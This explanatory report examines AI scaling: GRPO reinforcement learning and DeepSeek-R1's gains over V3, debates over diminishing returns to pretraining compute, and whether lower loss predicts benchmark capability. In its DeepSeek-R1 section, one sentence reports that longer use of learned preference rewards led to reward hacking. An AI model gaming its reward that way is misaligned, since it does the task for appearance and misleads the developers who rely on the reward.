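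Reinforcement learning with verifiable rewards removes the learned estimate wherever a simple program can check the answer. DeepSeek's method, group-relative policy optimisation (GRPO), works like this:

1. The model writes several answers to one question, for example eight answers to a mathematics problem. It picks each token at random according to its probabilities, so the answers differ.
2. A program compares each final result with the known solution and gives a reward of 1 or 0. Suppose that two of the eight answers are correct.
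3. The program converts rewards into advantages, which measure how much better or worse each answer did than the group:

   advantage = (reward − group mean) / group standard deviation

Two of the eight answers are correct, so the mean is 2/8 = 0.25 and the standard deviation is √(0.25 × 0.75) = 0.433. A correct answer gets (1 − 0.25)/0.433 = +1.73, and a wrong one gets (0 − 0.25)/0.433 = −0.58. The optimiser then changes the parameters to make the two correct answers more likely and the six wrong ones less likely. The updated model writes new answers, and the cycle repeats.

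The quantity that the optimiser tries to increase in step 4 is, apart from two safeguards, the average over the group of

(new probability of the answer / old probability) × advantage

Before the update every ratio is 1, so the average is (2 × 1.73 − 6 × 0.58)/8, which is zero apart from rounding. If the update makes each correct answer 10% more likely and each wrong one 10% less likely, the average rises to about 0.09. As safeguards, the method caps the credit the model can get for a large change in a single update and adds a small penalty for drifting from a reference copy of the model, which DeepSeek replaced with the latest version every 400 steps.

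A correct answer gets a larger advantage when correct answers are rarer. If only one answer in eight is correct, its advantage is +2.65. If all eight are correct or all eight are wrong, there is no difference within the group and the model learns nothing from the question, so developers need questions that the model can solve some of the time. The method also gives every token in an answer the same advantage, so a solution that makes an error, corrects it and reaches the right result gets +1.73 for every token, including those in the mistaken steps.

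Proximal policy optimisation, an older method, trains a second network to estimate how well a half-finished answer will turn out. This network is usually about as large as the model itself. GRPO instead uses the average score of a group of answers, which saves memory and computing power. In DeepSeek's test on mathematics problems, the older method did almost as well after careful tuning, so the choice of algorithm probably matters less than the reward.

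Cross-entropy measures the gap between a model's predictions and a given text. With this objective, the model writes the text itself, and two correct solutions earn the same reward even if they have no sentence in common. The objective's value also doesn't show how good the model is. The advantages in every group add up to zero, so the value starts each round at zero whether the model solves a quarter of the problems or three-quarters. Researchers track the average reward or a benchmark score instead.

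### DeepSeek-R1

DeepSeek applied the method to V3-Base, the pretrained network behind V3. For the first model, R1-Zero, Guo and colleagues left out the usual fine-tuning on sample answers because they suspected that human solutions would restrict what the model tried. They used a short template to instruct the model to write its reasoning before its answer. The reward gave equal weight to a correct answer and to keeping to the format. Programs checked results in mathematics and logic, and ran tests on code. The mathematics questions included no proofs, which are too hard to check automatically. At each training step the model wrote 16 answers to each of 32 questions, so over 10,400 steps it produced about 5.3 million answers.

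During training, R1-Zero's score on the 2024 AIME, a competition for strong American high-school students, rose from 15.6% to 77.9%. When the researchers took the most common of 16 answers to each problem, it reached 86.7%. The answers also grew steadily longer, although the reward did not favour longer answers, and words such as "wait", "mistake" and "verify" became five to seven times as frequent.

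Training R1-Zero took about 101,000 hours on Nvidia H800 processors, which added about 4% to the 2.66 million hours used to pretrain V3. The Chinchilla formula gives a rough estimate that 4% more pretraining compute, split evenly between a larger model and more text, would cut the reducible loss by a little over half of one percent. It is hard to believe that such a small improvement in prediction would have raised the AIME score fivefold. This contrast is probably the best single argument for the view.

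R1-Zero was awkward to use, since it mixed English and Chinese in its reasoning and was weak outside subjects with checkable answers. DeepSeek therefore built the released model, R1, in four stages:

- It fine-tuned V3-Base on a few thousand examples of readable reasoning, which it made by cleaning up correct answers from R1-Zero.
- It ran reinforcement learning with automatic checks and a small reward for staying in one language.
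- It fine-tuned again on about 800,000 examples. Roughly 600,000 were reasoning answers that the model from the second stage had written and that had passed a check, and the rest covered writing, translation and similar tasks.
- It ran a last round of reinforcement learning with both automatic checks and learned preference rewards.

*Reinforcement Learning for LLM Post-Training* (2024), a survey, explains that the preference rewards came last because the reasoning skills had to be established first. DeepSeek used these rewards in only the final 400 of 1,700 steps because it had found that using them for longer led to reward hacking.

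### The comparison with V3

V3 and R1 share a pretrained network, so differences in pretraining data or model size can't explain the gap between them.

| Test | V3 | R1-Zero | R1 |
|---|---|---|---|
| AIME 2024 (mathematics) | 39.2% | 77.9% | 79.8% |
| CNMO 2024 (Chinese mathematics olympiad) | 43.2% | 88.1% | 78.8% |
| MATH-500 (mathematics) | 90.2% | 95.9% | 97.3% |
| GPQA Diamond (graduate-level science) | 59.1% | 75.8% | 71.5% |
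| Codeforces (programming contests, rating) | 1,134 | 1,444 | 2,029 |
| SWE-bench Verified (software repairs) | 42.0% | 43.2% | 49.2% |
| MMLU (academic knowledge) | 88.5% | 88.8% | 90.8% |
| IF-Eval (following instructions) | 86.1% | 46.6% | 83.3% |
| Chinese SimpleQA (facts) | 68.0% | 66.4% | 63.7% |

R1 improved most in mathematics and contest programming, where the training rewards came from. It improved little on academic knowledge and got worse at Chinese factual questions. It also improved only modestly at software repair, and DeepSeek had done little reinforcement learning on such tasks because the tests take a long time to run.

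Memorised answers probably don't explain why R1 scored higher than V3. V3-Base's training text runs to July 2024, so it could have included discussions of the 2024 contests, although DeepSeek filtered out matching passages. On the 2025 AIME, which took place after that text was collected, R1 solved an average of 11.3 of the 15 problems and V3 solved 3.3.

In Epoch AI's September 2026 table, DeepSeek's V3 scores 133.1 on the capabilities index and R1 scores 139.7. The 90% intervals, 128.6 to 135.6 and 137.3 to 140.8, do not overlap. DeepSeek released the two models 25 days apart, but a gain of 6.6 points would have taken about ten months at the pre-April 2024 rate of about 8 points a year. There is a similar gap between the two versions of Qwen3-235B that Alibaba released in July 2025. The version that reasons at length scored 144.8, and the other scored 139.0.

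But V3 had already had some training with the new objective. DeepSeek had used GRPO with automatic checks in V3's post-training, and had fine-tuned V3 on text from an early version of R1. The comparison is therefore between a little reinforcement learning and a lot of it, and may understate the effect. In an older model, V2.5, training on R1's answers alone raised the MATH-500 score from 74.6% to 83.2% and nearly doubled the average length of answers on that test, from 769 tokens to 1,510.

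### Longer answers

R1 uses far more computing power per answer than an ordinary model. On a set of 2024 mathematics contests, it wrote an average of 8,793 tokens of reasoning per problem, and over 18,000 on the hardest ones. V3's mathematics scores in the table are identical to those in the *DeepSeek-V3 Technical Report*, which cut answers off at 8,192 tokens, while R1 could write up to 32,768. The comparison therefore changes both the training objective and the computing power used per answer.

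There is some evidence that answer length matters by itself. At step 8,200 of R1-Zero's training, DeepSeek doubled the maximum answer length without changing the objective, and both the length of the answers and the scores jumped.

Extra tokens don't help every model, however. Guo and colleagues tried to match R1's token use with OpenAI's GPT-4o, which solved 24.7% of the 2024 contest problems with 711 tokens per answer. R1 solved 61.8%. Taking a majority vote over 16 GPT-4o answers used about 11,400 tokens per problem, more than R1, and barely improved the result. On the AIME, even 64 answers per problem raised GPT-4o's score only from 9.3% to 13.4%. This control is useful but flawed, because GPT-4o comes from a different pretrained network. Voting is also a crude way to use more tokens, since each attempt starts from nothing and can't correct the one before. A better experiment would give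 V3 as many tokens as R1, and would also limit R1 to answers as short as V3's.

An intermediate result from R1's development helps separate the effect of reinforcement learning from that of longer reasoning. After the first stage of training, in which the model learned from examples to write long reasoning, it scored 59.0% on the AIME. After the second stage, which used reinforcement learning, it scored 74.0%. Both versions reason at length, so the 15-point gain is less likely to be an effect of length alone. However, DeepSeek doesn't give the average length at each stage, and the second version may still have written more.

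Supporters can also reply that the new objective works through longer answers. R1-Zero wasn't rewarded for length, but it came to write more because longer attempts that included some checking were more often correct on hard problems. The gain from longer answers counts when judging whether the new objective led to more capable systems, but it has to be excluded when judging whether models became better for a given amount of computing power, and the published results don't show how much improvement would be left. A developer also saves money on training but then pays for thousands of extra tokens whenever somebody asks a hard question.

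The same stages also make it hard to separate the effect of the objective from the effect of the data. In the first stage, ordinary next-token training on a few thousand examples raised the network's score from about 16% to 59.0%. DeepSeek saw something similar with Alibaba's Qwen2.5-32B, which reached 47.0% on the AIME after reinforcement learning but 72.6% after next-token training on the 800,000 examples from R1's development. So the old objective can pass on most of the benefit once a stronger model has written the text. The examples wouldn't exist without reinforcement learning, which favours the objective as the original cause, but everyone who trains on them afterwards is using the old objective with better data.

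The gap also narrowed quickly. A March 2025 update of V3, which still answers without a separate reasoning phase, scored 137.1 on Epoch AI's index, only 2.6 points below the first R1. R1's update in May scored 142.0.

Even if the new objective caused the whole 6.6-point difference between V3 and R1, that is a one-time gain. Added to the earlier trend of 8 points a year, it would produce one year of 14.6 points, very close to the faster pace that Epoch AI measured, and the next year's gain would fall back to 8. Reinforcement learning would have to add a similar amount every year to sustain the faster pace, and whether it can depends on how much more developers gain from it as they use more computing power.

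## The view that returns are diminishing

The scaling laws for pretraining imply that each further cut in the loss takes more resources than the one before. Critics of scaling use the same formulas as its supporters but emphasize these rising requirements. Some also claim, more boldly, that recent models did worse than the formulas predicted. The essayist Gwern, in *Scaling 'Diminishing Returns'*, argues that news of diminishing returns must refer to this bolder claim, since returns to scale have always diminished. There is strong evidence that the requirements rise, but only weak evidence that models fell short of the scaling laws.

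### The price of halving the loss

In the Chinchilla formula, the extra loss from limited text is B/D^β. To halve it, a developer has to multiply the text by a factor k for which k^β = 2, so

k = 2^(1/β)

With the published β of 0.28, k is about 12. With the 0.37 that Besiroglu and colleagues fitted, it is about 7. The next halving takes another factor of 12 or 7. Starting from Chinchilla's 1.4 trillion tokens, the numbers soon become very large:

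| Halvings | Data term, published constants | Tokens needed (trillions) | Data term, re-fitted constants | Tokens needed (trillions) |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 0 | 0.163 | 1.4 | 0.075 | 1.4 |
| 1 | 0.081 | 17 | 0.037 | 9.3 |
| 2 | 0.041 | 198 | 0.019 | 62 |
| 3 | 0.020 | 2,350 | 0.009 | 411 |

With the re-fitted exponent, each halving takes less data, but there is also less to halve. The first halving would raise the typical probability of the right token by only about half a percentage point. Neither set of constants is therefore encouraging for a developer relying on text alone.

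A developer with more computing power would normally enlarge the model as well as the dataset. For a run that balances the two, *Small-Scale Experiments* (2026) gives the exponent for compute as αβ/(α + β), which is about 0.15 with the published constants and 0.18 with the re-fitted ones. Halving the whole reducible loss therefore takes roughly 90 or 50 times the compute, respectively. These figures are rough. The same paper cites a survey that found scaling-law estimates hard to reproduce, and unreliable when fitted to small models.

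### Ord's scaling paradox

The philosopher Toby Ord arrived at a far larger number in *The Scaling Paradox* (2025), an essay for the research organisation Forethought. He begins with the graphs from Kaplan and colleagues that supporters of scaling often show. Both axes are logarithmic, and each is stretched so that the line runs from corner to corner, so the apparent slope doesn't show how quickly the loss falls. On the first graph, cutting the loss from 6 to 3 takes a million times the compute.

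Ord then defines accuracy as 1/loss, so that halving the loss doubles the accuracy. The exponent for compute in the 2020 paper was 0.050, or one-twentieth, and turning the formula round gives

compute ∝ accuracy^20

Doubling accuracy requires doubling compute 20 times, which is about a millionfold increase. By the same method, the amount of text has to grow as the 11th power of accuracy and the number of parameters as the 13th. Computer scientists rarely call a problem tractable if the resources it needs grow that steeply, and the powers they usually encounter are no higher than 3. Ord told the 80,000 Hours podcast that developers had doubled accuracy once and would need another millionfold increase in compute to do it again. After that, he said, "probably it's game over".

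Ord doesn't think better algorithms avoid the diminishing returns. At the time, Epoch AI estimated that training compute was growing fourfold a year and that algorithmic improvements were cutting the compute needed for a given result to about a third each year. Together, these make effective compute grow about twelvefold a year. But Ord argues that the algorithmic improvements only lower the constant in front of the formula and leave the power of 20 unchanged, much as Hestness and colleagues had found in 2017.

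The figure of a million is less reliable than it looks because it comes from an equation that leaves out irreducible loss, the loss that even a perfect model would have. The Chinchilla formula puts this at 1.69, so no amount of compute could halve Chinchilla's loss of 1.94, but 50 to 90 times the compute would halve the reducible part. At least part of the Chinchilla curve's bend away from a power law comes from the irreducible loss, though Ord counts the bend as even worse scaling.

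Ord's definition of accuracy also makes the gains look small. A model with a loss of 6 typically gives the right token a probability of 0.25%, and one with a loss of 3 gives it 5%. The probability is twenty times as high, but accuracy by his definition only doubles.

Ord's figures put GPT-3 at about 70 times the compute of GPT-2, and GPT-4 at about 70 times that of GPT-3. Under the Chinchilla scaling law, each step should have roughly halved the reducible loss, and people noticed both improvements. Ord responds that in any other field, people would expect to notice an improvement after using 70 times the resources.

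He does not deny that progress has been fast. AI has improved impressively per year but poorly per unit of computing power, and his growth rates show how both can be true. Compute that grows fourfold a year rises a millionfold in ten years, and effective compute, growing twelvefold a year, does so in under six. The steady proportional gains of the scaling laws continue as long as compute keeps multiplying, but each gain takes more compute than the last.

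Scaling may be worth paying for even if returns are diminishing. Ord suggests that its early supporters saw a lot of room to raise spending, and that the value of AI may grow much faster than its technical quality. A system that could replace more than half of human labour might repay even a very high training cost. *Thoughts on Toby Ord's AI scaling series*, a reader's response, adds that there may be a threshold effect when people use the models, since a single $100,000 query might solve an open research problem that a $100 query can't. Small reductions in error might also let a model finish much longer tasks.

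Georgetown University's Center for Security and Emerging Technology (CSET) likewise argues that shrinking gains can still justify rising costs. It estimated that a billion-dollar version of one model would reach a pass rate of about 80% and a trillion-dollar version only 90%, so spending a thousand times as much would halve the failure rate. But people had already beaten both figures by using existing models more inventively, which is evidence against forecasting capability from spending alone.

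### The slowdown reports of 2024

Ord's argument would hold even if every new model performed exactly as its scaling law predicted. Late in 2024, however, press reports suggested that new models were doing worse than developers had hoped. *Next-Gen Models Show Limited Gains*, a digest of these reports from the education company DeepLearning.AI, covers three laboratories, citing anonymous employees at each. OpenAI's next model, Orion, had matched GPT-4 after a quarter of its training, but the finished model improved on GPT-4 by far less than GPT-4 had improved on GPT-3. Google's next Gemini had gained less than expected from more data and computing power. Anthropic had delayed Claude 3.5 Opus because the model's performance didn't match its size and cost.

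Part of the problem was a shortage of good text that developers hadn't already used. OpenAI had tried adding synthetic text generated by other models, and found that Orion resembled its predecessors too closely.

The detail about Orion's training is less damning than it sounds, because a power law predicts something similar. Most of the improvement in any run comes early. The last three-quarters of a run multiply the text by four, but this shrinks the data term by only 32% with the published constants and about 40% with the re-fitted ones. To show that Orion had fallen below its scaling law, someone would have to compare its final loss with the loss that OpenAI had predicted, whereas the employees complained that it fell short of expectations.

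People in the industry disagreed. Sam Altman, OpenAI's chief executive, said "there is no wall". Dario Amodei, who runs Anthropic, saw no sign of levelling off but said it could come at any time. Ilya Sutskever, a co-founder of OpenAI who had left to start a rival laboratory, said that the age of scaling was over and the age of discovery had returned. He added in a talk at the NeurIPS conference that December that the field had reached "peak data", because there is only one internet. All three had a commercial stake in the answer. Narayanan, Kapoor and Ströbl (2024), in *Is AI progress slowing down?*, thought it was too early to declare model scaling dead.

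### GPT-4.5

OpenAI released Orion as GPT-4.5 in February 2025. It scored 137.6 on Epoch AI's capabilities index. The reasoning model o1, which OpenAI had built on the smaller GPT-4o and released two months earlier, scored 142.7, and the two 90% intervals don't overlap. Josh You, an analyst at Epoch AI, told the AI publication Transformer that he believed OpenAI had found GPT-4.5 worse at coding than a smaller Anthropic model, which he called "a big disaster" from OpenAI's perspective.

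GPT-4.5 looks better when compared with other models without reasoning training. It scored about 8 points more than the latest GPT-4o, and Epoch AI puts the trend for such models at 6 points a year. It was also 2 points above the trend line, but this is a weak test because GPT-4.5 is one of the ten models used to fit the line and the interval around its score is more than 4 points wide. Scaling up pretraining had worked about as well as before. But OpenAI had gained 13 points by training GPT-4o to reason, and within seven weeks its cheaper GPT-4.1 had matched GPT-4.5's score.

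It is also doubtful that scaling had been properly tested when commentators declared that it no longer worked, because it isn't clear that anyone had repeated the increase in compute from GPT-3 to GPT-4. According to Transformer, each earlier GPT generation used roughly a hundred times the compute of the one before, and continuing the trend would have required about 10²⁷ operations for GPT-5, some 50 times GPT-4's total. A hundredfold increase over GPT-4 would have taken months on about 800,000 of the processors then in common use. OpenAI had about 500,000 at the start of 2025, by You's estimate, and needed many of them to serve customers and run experiments. Some people thought that Elon Musk's company xAI might have completed a run of 10²⁷ operations, but other estimates put it nearer 10²⁶, about five times GPT-4's total.

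OpenAI then used less pretraining compute for GPT-5, released in August 2025, than it had for GPT-4.5, according to Epoch AI. GPT-5 scored 150. For a while, reasoning training had offered gains comparable to those from pretraining at a tiny fraction of the cost. Bob McGrew, formerly OpenAI's chief research officer, wrote that pretraining "isn't dead" and was only on hold until further gains from reasoning became as expensive as gains from pretraining. On this account, the pause made economic sense. It still supports the critics' view, because developers turned away from pretraining when something else gave a better return.

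Grok 4, which xAI released in July 2025, also supports the view that returns are diminishing. According to Transformer, xAI had pretrained it on more data than any earlier model, but it scored 146.9, slightly below OpenAI's o3 from three months before. Andrew Lohn of CSET thought xAI had tried to "brute force" its way to a result without the algorithmic improvements its rivals had made.

### The return of pretraining

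Google's Gemini 3 Pro, released in November 2025, scored 153.1, about 7 points more than the June version of Gemini 2.5 Pro. Oriol Vinyals, one of the Gemini project's leaders, wrote on X that both pretraining and post-training had improved, that the jump in pretraining was drastic, and that he saw no walls ahead. He was describing his own company's product and didn't separate the effect of more data and compute from that of better methods. Still, his statement is hard to reconcile with the idea that pretraining could no longer improve models.

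OpenAI's GPT-6 Astra followed in September 2026. Infobae's *OpenAI entrenó GPT-6 Astra con 100.000 GPUs* (2026) reports that OpenAI trained it on 100,000 processors for 90 to 120 days, at an estimated cost of $500 million to $1 billion. GPT-4 had reportedly taken about 25,000 processors and a similar length of time. If Astra's processors were at least as fast as the H100, which is about three times as fast as the chips used for GPT-4, the run used at least twelve times GPT-4's compute. That is a large increase, though well short of another hundredfold step. OpenAI's *GPT-6 Astra* credits "big bets across pre-training, reinforcement learning, and alignment" and reports a score of 98% on the hardest tier of FrontierMath. It doesn't separate the contributions of these three areas, so Astra is better evidence of continued gains from large training runs than of continued gains from more text.

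### Small models that beat large ones

Sara Hooker, formerly head of AI research at Cohere, makes a different case against scaling. Her 2024 paper, *On the Limitations of Compute Thresholds as a Governance Strategy*, asked whether bigger is always better. According to DAIR.AI's summary of her later essay, *On the Slow Death of Scaling*, the relationship between training compute and performance has become highly uncertain, and small models now routinely outperform much larger ones. Meta's Llama 3-8B, with 8 billion parameters, beats Falcon-180B, and Aya 23 8B beats the 176-billion-parameter BLOOM. Dubach's *The Most Expensive Assumption in AI* adds that Hooker found the same pattern in two years of submissions to a public leaderboard.

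Hooker credits methods that add little training compute, such as fine-tuning on instructions, training small models on the output of large ones, and letting models look up documents. She expects future gains from computing power applied when a model is used, from synthetic data that developers can shape to their needs, and from better interfaces. She has a financial interest in this view as a co-founder of Adaption Labs, which TechCrunch's *Why Cohere's ex-AI research lead is betting against the scaling race* describes as built on the idea that scaling language models has become inefficient.

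Epoch AI's index broadly supports her first example. Llama 3-8B scores 116.3 and Falcon-180B 111.7, although their intervals overlap widely. But Meta released its model seven months later, and methods had improved in the meantime. A fairer test of size compares models that one developer released together. Meta released three sizes of Llama 3.1 on the same day in July 2024:

| Model | Parameters (billions) | ECI | Points per doubling of size |
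|---|---|---|---|
| Llama 3.1-8B | 8 | 115.4 | – |
| Llama 3.1-70B | 70 | 125.5 | 3.2 |
| Llama 3.1-405B | 405 | 129.0 | 1.4 |

The larger models did better, but each doubling in size helped less at the top of the range. The intervals for the two larger models overlap, so the decline in gains may be smaller or larger than it looks.

Hooker's examples compare parameter counts, so they provide little evidence about returns to data. A small model can beat a large one because its developer trained it on much more text, as many developers now do. Returns to model size can therefore fall while returns to data remain strong.

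Her other main argument is that scaling laws reliably predict only the pretraining loss. Dubach quotes her as calling results on actual tasks "murky or inconsistent". This counts against confident forecasts that more compute will bring particular abilities. It also weakens Ord's argument, because if loss is a poor guide to capability, smaller reductions in loss don't show that gains in capability are shrinking.

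### Which forms of the view survive

The prediction that AI progress as a whole would stall has failed so far. According to *Is Deep Learning Actually Hitting a Wall?*, the cognitive scientist Gary Marcus argued in April 2024 that language models were reaching diminishing returns. He had a point at the time, since on Epoch AI's current figures the best score had risen by only 1.4 points in the 13 months since GPT-4. Over the next 26 months it rose by about 35 points, to 162.5 for Anthropic's Claude Fable 5.

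Marcus had earlier argued against the belief that scaling up language models would be enough to reach general intelligence, and in *"Scale Is All You Need" is dead* he claims to have been proved right. He has a better case there, because developers did add something new, reasoning training, and models without it had been improving at less than half the later pace. It is harder to judge whether pretraining specifically is exhausted. Google's and OpenAI's statements count against that claim, but neither company has shown how much of its gains came from pretraining.

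Later results haven't contradicted the part of the view that concerns rising cost. Jensen Huang, the head of Nvidia, expects the next model to need 400,000 processors, according to Infobae. At the same hourly prices, a run as long as Astra's would then cost $2 billion to $4 billion. By the Chinchilla arithmetic, four times the compute cuts the reducible loss by about a fifth. Cutting about a fifth of what remains would take 1.6 million processors and $8 billion to $16 billion, unless cheaper chips or better methods lowered the cost.

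Progress can stay fast as long as companies can pay such bills and build the data centres in time. Epoch AI's *Compute scaling will slow down due to increasing lead times* argues that the growth of training compute will have to slow at some point, partly because investors won't commit enormous sums while the returns are so uncertain. It predicts that AI progress will slow as well. Epoch AI's *AI scaling* puts recent growth in computing capacity at 2.6-fold a year. Training runs can't grow fourfold a year for long, because they would take up an ever larger share of that capacity.

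*Slowdown After 2028*, an essay on the forum LessWrong, estimates that growth in pretraining compute will slow around 2029 unless AI has become a transformative commercial success by then. Without that success, it estimates that repeating this decade's growth would take until about 2050. In a milder slowdown, with compute growing twofold a year instead of fourfold, each halving of the reducible loss would take about six years instead of three, even if the scaling law stayed the same.

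## Whether lower loss means greater capability

Scaling laws predict loss, but most forecasts of AI progress concern what systems will be able to do. Supporters of scaling and critics such as Ord often assume that loss and capability move together, though Hooker disputes this. If capability follows loss closely, gains on real tasks should shrink as the reductions in loss do. Otherwise, capability could improve faster or slower than the loss suggests.

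### Models with the same loss

The best evidence that loss and capability are closely linked comes from a controlled experiment. In *Understanding Emergent Abilities of Language Models from the Loss Perspective*, Du, Zeng and colleagues (2024) trained more than 30 models of different sizes, with nearly identical architectures, on the same mix of English and Chinese text, tokenized the same way. They trained three of these models, with 1.5, 6 and 32 billion parameters, on 2.5 to 3 trillion tokens and tested them on 12 benchmarks about every 43 billion tokens.

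Scores for all three model sizes fell on one curve when plotted against loss. A small model trained for a long time and a large one trained briefly did about equally well when their losses matched. On a set of trivia questions, the rank correlation between loss and score was −0.996, where −1 would mean that a lower loss always went with a higher score. Another 28 small models, each trained on 33 to 500 billion tokens, gave much the same curves.

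This result holds within a family of models that share their training text. Du and colleagues also read losses and scores off the published charts for Meta's first LLaMA models. Most of those points fell on a single curve too, but that curve was specific to LLaMA. *Small-Scale Experiments* cites work by Mayilvahanan and colleagues (2025) that found the same pattern across models that differed in design, training settings and tokens, but only when the training text was the same.

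### Forecasting a benchmark score

Meta used a related method to forecast the performance of its largest Llama 3 model before training it. *The Llama 3 Herd of Models* (2024) describes two steps:

1. Meta trained small models with up to 10²² operations and fitted a line showing how the likelihood they gave to the correct benchmark answers rose with compute.
2. It then fitted an S-curve from that likelihood to the share of questions answered correctly, using the small models and the older Llama 2 family.

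On ARC Challenge, a set of school science questions, the forecast was only slightly below the actual score. The final run used 3.8 × 10²⁵ operations, almost 4,000 times as many as the largest of the small runs.

This long extrapolation is weaker support for the link with pretraining loss than it first appears. The intermediate quantity is the model's loss on the correct benchmark answers, which can behave differently from its average loss on general text. The second step also used Llama 2 models trained with far more compute than the small runs. ARC Challenge is also a forgiving example, because the finished model scores 96.9% on it after fine-tuning, and so close to full marks even a sizeable error in the likelihood hardly changes the score.

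Researchers at Apple left loss out altogether. Krajewski, Shidani and colleagues (2025), in *Revisiting the Scaling Properties of Downstream Metrics in Large Language Model Training*, carried out 130 training runs with models of up to 17 billion parameters and fitted scores on 12 benchmarks directly to compute:

−ln Q = A / C^α

Q is the share of correct answers, adjusted for guessing, C is compute, and A and α vary by benchmark. When they used the smaller runs to predict runs up to 6.7 times larger, the average error was about 2 percentage points, though it reached 5.6 on school mathematics. They found this more accurate than the two-step method, in which the errors of both steps add up, but they extrapolated over a much shorter range than Meta had.

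The formula also shows why a benchmark is a poor guide to acceleration. Suppose a model scores 6%, and a developer repeatedly multiplies compute by the factor that halves −ln Q. The score rises to 25%, then 50%, 71%, 84% and 92%. The gains grow from 19 points to 25 and then shrink to 8, so progress seems to speed up and then slow down, even though every step multiplies compute by the same factor.

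### Abilities that appear abruptly

Predicting a large model's performance on a task from smaller models' results requires smaller models that do better than chance, and on some tasks none do. *Emergent Abilities of Large Language Models* (Wei, Tay et al., 2022) defines an ability as emergent if smaller models lack it and larger ones have it, so extrapolating from the smaller models' results would not have predicted it. On simple arithmetic problems, GPT-3 models scored close to zero until they reached 13 billion parameters, and Google's LaMDA models until they reached 68 billion. On MMLU, models from three families did no better than guessing when trained with around 10²² operations, but clearly better with 3 to 5 × 10²³.

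GPT-3 did no better than chance on a test of whether a word has the same meaning in two sentences. Its developers suspected that the network design or the next-token objective was the cause, and suggested training a model of similar size that could read in both directions. Google's PaLM later did better than chance using next-token prediction and without reading in both directions, after training with about eight times GPT-3's compute.

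Schaeffer, Miranda and Koyejo (2023), in *Are Emergent Abilities of Large Language Models a Mirage?*, argue that the scoring rule creates most of these jumps. If a model gets each token right with probability p, and the answer has L tokens that must all be right, then

chance of a correct answer ≈ p^L

For a five-digit answer with one token per digit, this gives:

| Chance that each digit is right | Chance that the whole answer is right | Average number of wrong digits |
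|---|---|---|
| 50% | 3% | 2.5 |
| 70% | 17% | 1.5 |
| 90% | 59% | 0.5 |
| 95% | 77% | 0.25 |

When researchers count only perfect answers, scores stay near zero and then rise suddenly, but counting wrong digits instead shows that the same models improve steadily.

Schaeffer and colleagues tested whether apparent jumps in ability come from the scoring rule, using four GPT-3 models on two-digit multiplication and four-digit addition. The jump disappeared when they rescored the same answers by the number of wrong digits. It also largely disappeared when they still required every digit to be correct but asked many more questions, because the small models were occasionally correct. In BIG-bench, over 92% of the abilities that other researchers had labelled emergent appeared under just two scoring rules, one that requires an exact match and one that gives full marks or nothing on multiple-choice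 questions.

Du and colleagues replied with scoring rules that have no such cut-off. On MMLU and a similar Chinese test, they measured the probability that the model gave to the correct option. This probability stayed at chance level until the loss fell to about 2.2. Two sets of school mathematics problems had nearly the same threshold. Du and colleagues also found a weakness in the Brier score, a smooth measure that Schaeffer and colleagues had used to make LaMDA's jumps disappear. The score adds up the squared gaps between the model's probabilities and the right answer, so lower is better. If a test's four options are right equally often, a model that always gives option A a probability of 100% averages 1.5. If it learns only to give each option 25%, its score improves to 0.75, although its answers are still no better than chance.

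Scoring rules therefore explain many of the jumps, probably including most of those in arithmetic, but not all of them. *Emergent Abilities in Large Language Models* (2025), a survey of the dispute, reaches a similar conclusion. The remaining discontinuities it lists include cases where repeated training runs with different random starting points split into two groups instead of clustering around an average.

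Even when a strict scoring rule causes a sudden jump in scores, that rule may be the one that matters to users, since a sum with four correct digits out of five is still wrong. Usefulness can then rise suddenly while the loss falls smoothly. Such a jump isn't evidence that the underlying learning has sped up, even if it may surprise people.

### How often scores follow the loss

*Scaling Laws Are Unreliable for Downstream Tasks* (Lourie, Hu and Cho, 2025) examined how often benchmark scores improve smoothly as loss falls. It reanalyzed results on 46 tasks from an earlier study by Gadre and colleagues. On only 18 of them (39%) did scores improve smoothly enough to fit a simple formula. On the other 28, scores variously fell, rose before falling again, jumped, scattered widely or showed no trend.

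The simple formula works on 39% of tasks, but better models may still improve on the other 61%. Those include tasks on which scores jump suddenly, where better models do much better. Some of the irregularity comes from how researchers run the tests. Lourie and colleagues compared two research groups' results on the same tasks. On a quiz about everyday knowledge, scores followed a clean curve in one group's results and went up and down in the other's, where the questions had fewer answer choices. On a set of yes-or-no questions, one group's models had such similar losses that no trend was visible.

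Poorly chosen training settings may add to the problem. *Small-Scale Experiments*, which also has Lourie as first author, found that even the familiar law for loss disappears in small models if researchers don't search hard enough for good settings. There was no usable law with 4 or 16 combinations of settings per model size, but it was visible with 64 and accurate with 256. These errors carry over into forecasts of benchmark scores, so better tuning might make more tasks predictable, though this hasn't been shown yet.

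Other work suggests that the average loss hides useful information. *Neural Neural Scaling Laws* (2026) describes a network trained to forecast scores on 66 tasks from a model's earlier scores and its losses on individual tokens. Its average error was 1.99 percentage points, against 3.56 for a standard S-shaped formula. *Prescriptive Scaling Reveals the Evolution of Language Model Capabilities* (2026) says that simple laws often work in controlled experiments, but that forecasts of task performance are in general "substantially noisier and less reliable" than forecasts of loss. According to *Forecasting Downstream Performance of LLMs With Proxy Metrics* (2026), most methods also need either a family of models at several sizes or good scores from many existing models, and a developer trying out a new design has neither.

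### Equal loss from different data

Training data affects capability in ways the average loss can't show, because the average covers every kind of text and a benchmark tests only a few. Du and colleagues point out that the probability a model gives to a correct answer depends on its loss on that particular answer.

Suppose that 90% of the held-out text is prose and 10% is computer code. One model has a loss of 2.0 nats on prose and 1.0 on code, and another has 1.9 on both, so both models average 1.9. But on code, the first model typically gives the right token a probability of 37%, and the second only 15%. The first model was probably trained on more code. Under the theory of Michaud and colleagues, the two models have learned different skills that reduce loss by the same total.

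Lourie and colleagues found cases where the choice of text used to measure loss changed which training data appeared better. They compared models trained on two public text collections, C4 and RedPajama. Losses on different texts aren't comparable, so they had to measure every model on the same text. On CoQA, a test of answering questions in conversation, the RedPajama models did better at a given loss when that text was C4, but the C4 models did better when it was a collection of program code. A model that has seen little code will have a high loss on code even if it is good at conversation.

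Post-training further weakens the link between loss and capability. R1 is better at mathematics than V3, even though the two share a pretrained network. Loss is a good guide to capability when a developer keeps the training text fixed and enlarges the model or trains it for longer, but a poor one to progress across the industry, where developers keep changing both the data and the post-training.

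### Small gains on long tasks

Benchmarks made of short questions may also understate progress on long tasks. Ho and colleagues found that their benchmark-based capability score predicts the logarithm of METR's time horizon fairly well, with an R² of 0.85 (1 is a perfect fit). Equal gains in the score therefore correspond to roughly equal percentage increases in task length.

Sinha, Arun and colleagues (2025), in *The Illusion of Diminishing Returns*, offer an explanation for how small improvements could have such large effects. Suppose that a task consists of many steps, that a model gets each one right with probability p, and that a single mistake ruins the task. The chance of completing H steps is p^H, the same expression as for the five-digit answers. Setting it to one half and solving for H gives the length of task that the model completes half the time:

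H = ln 0.5 / ln p

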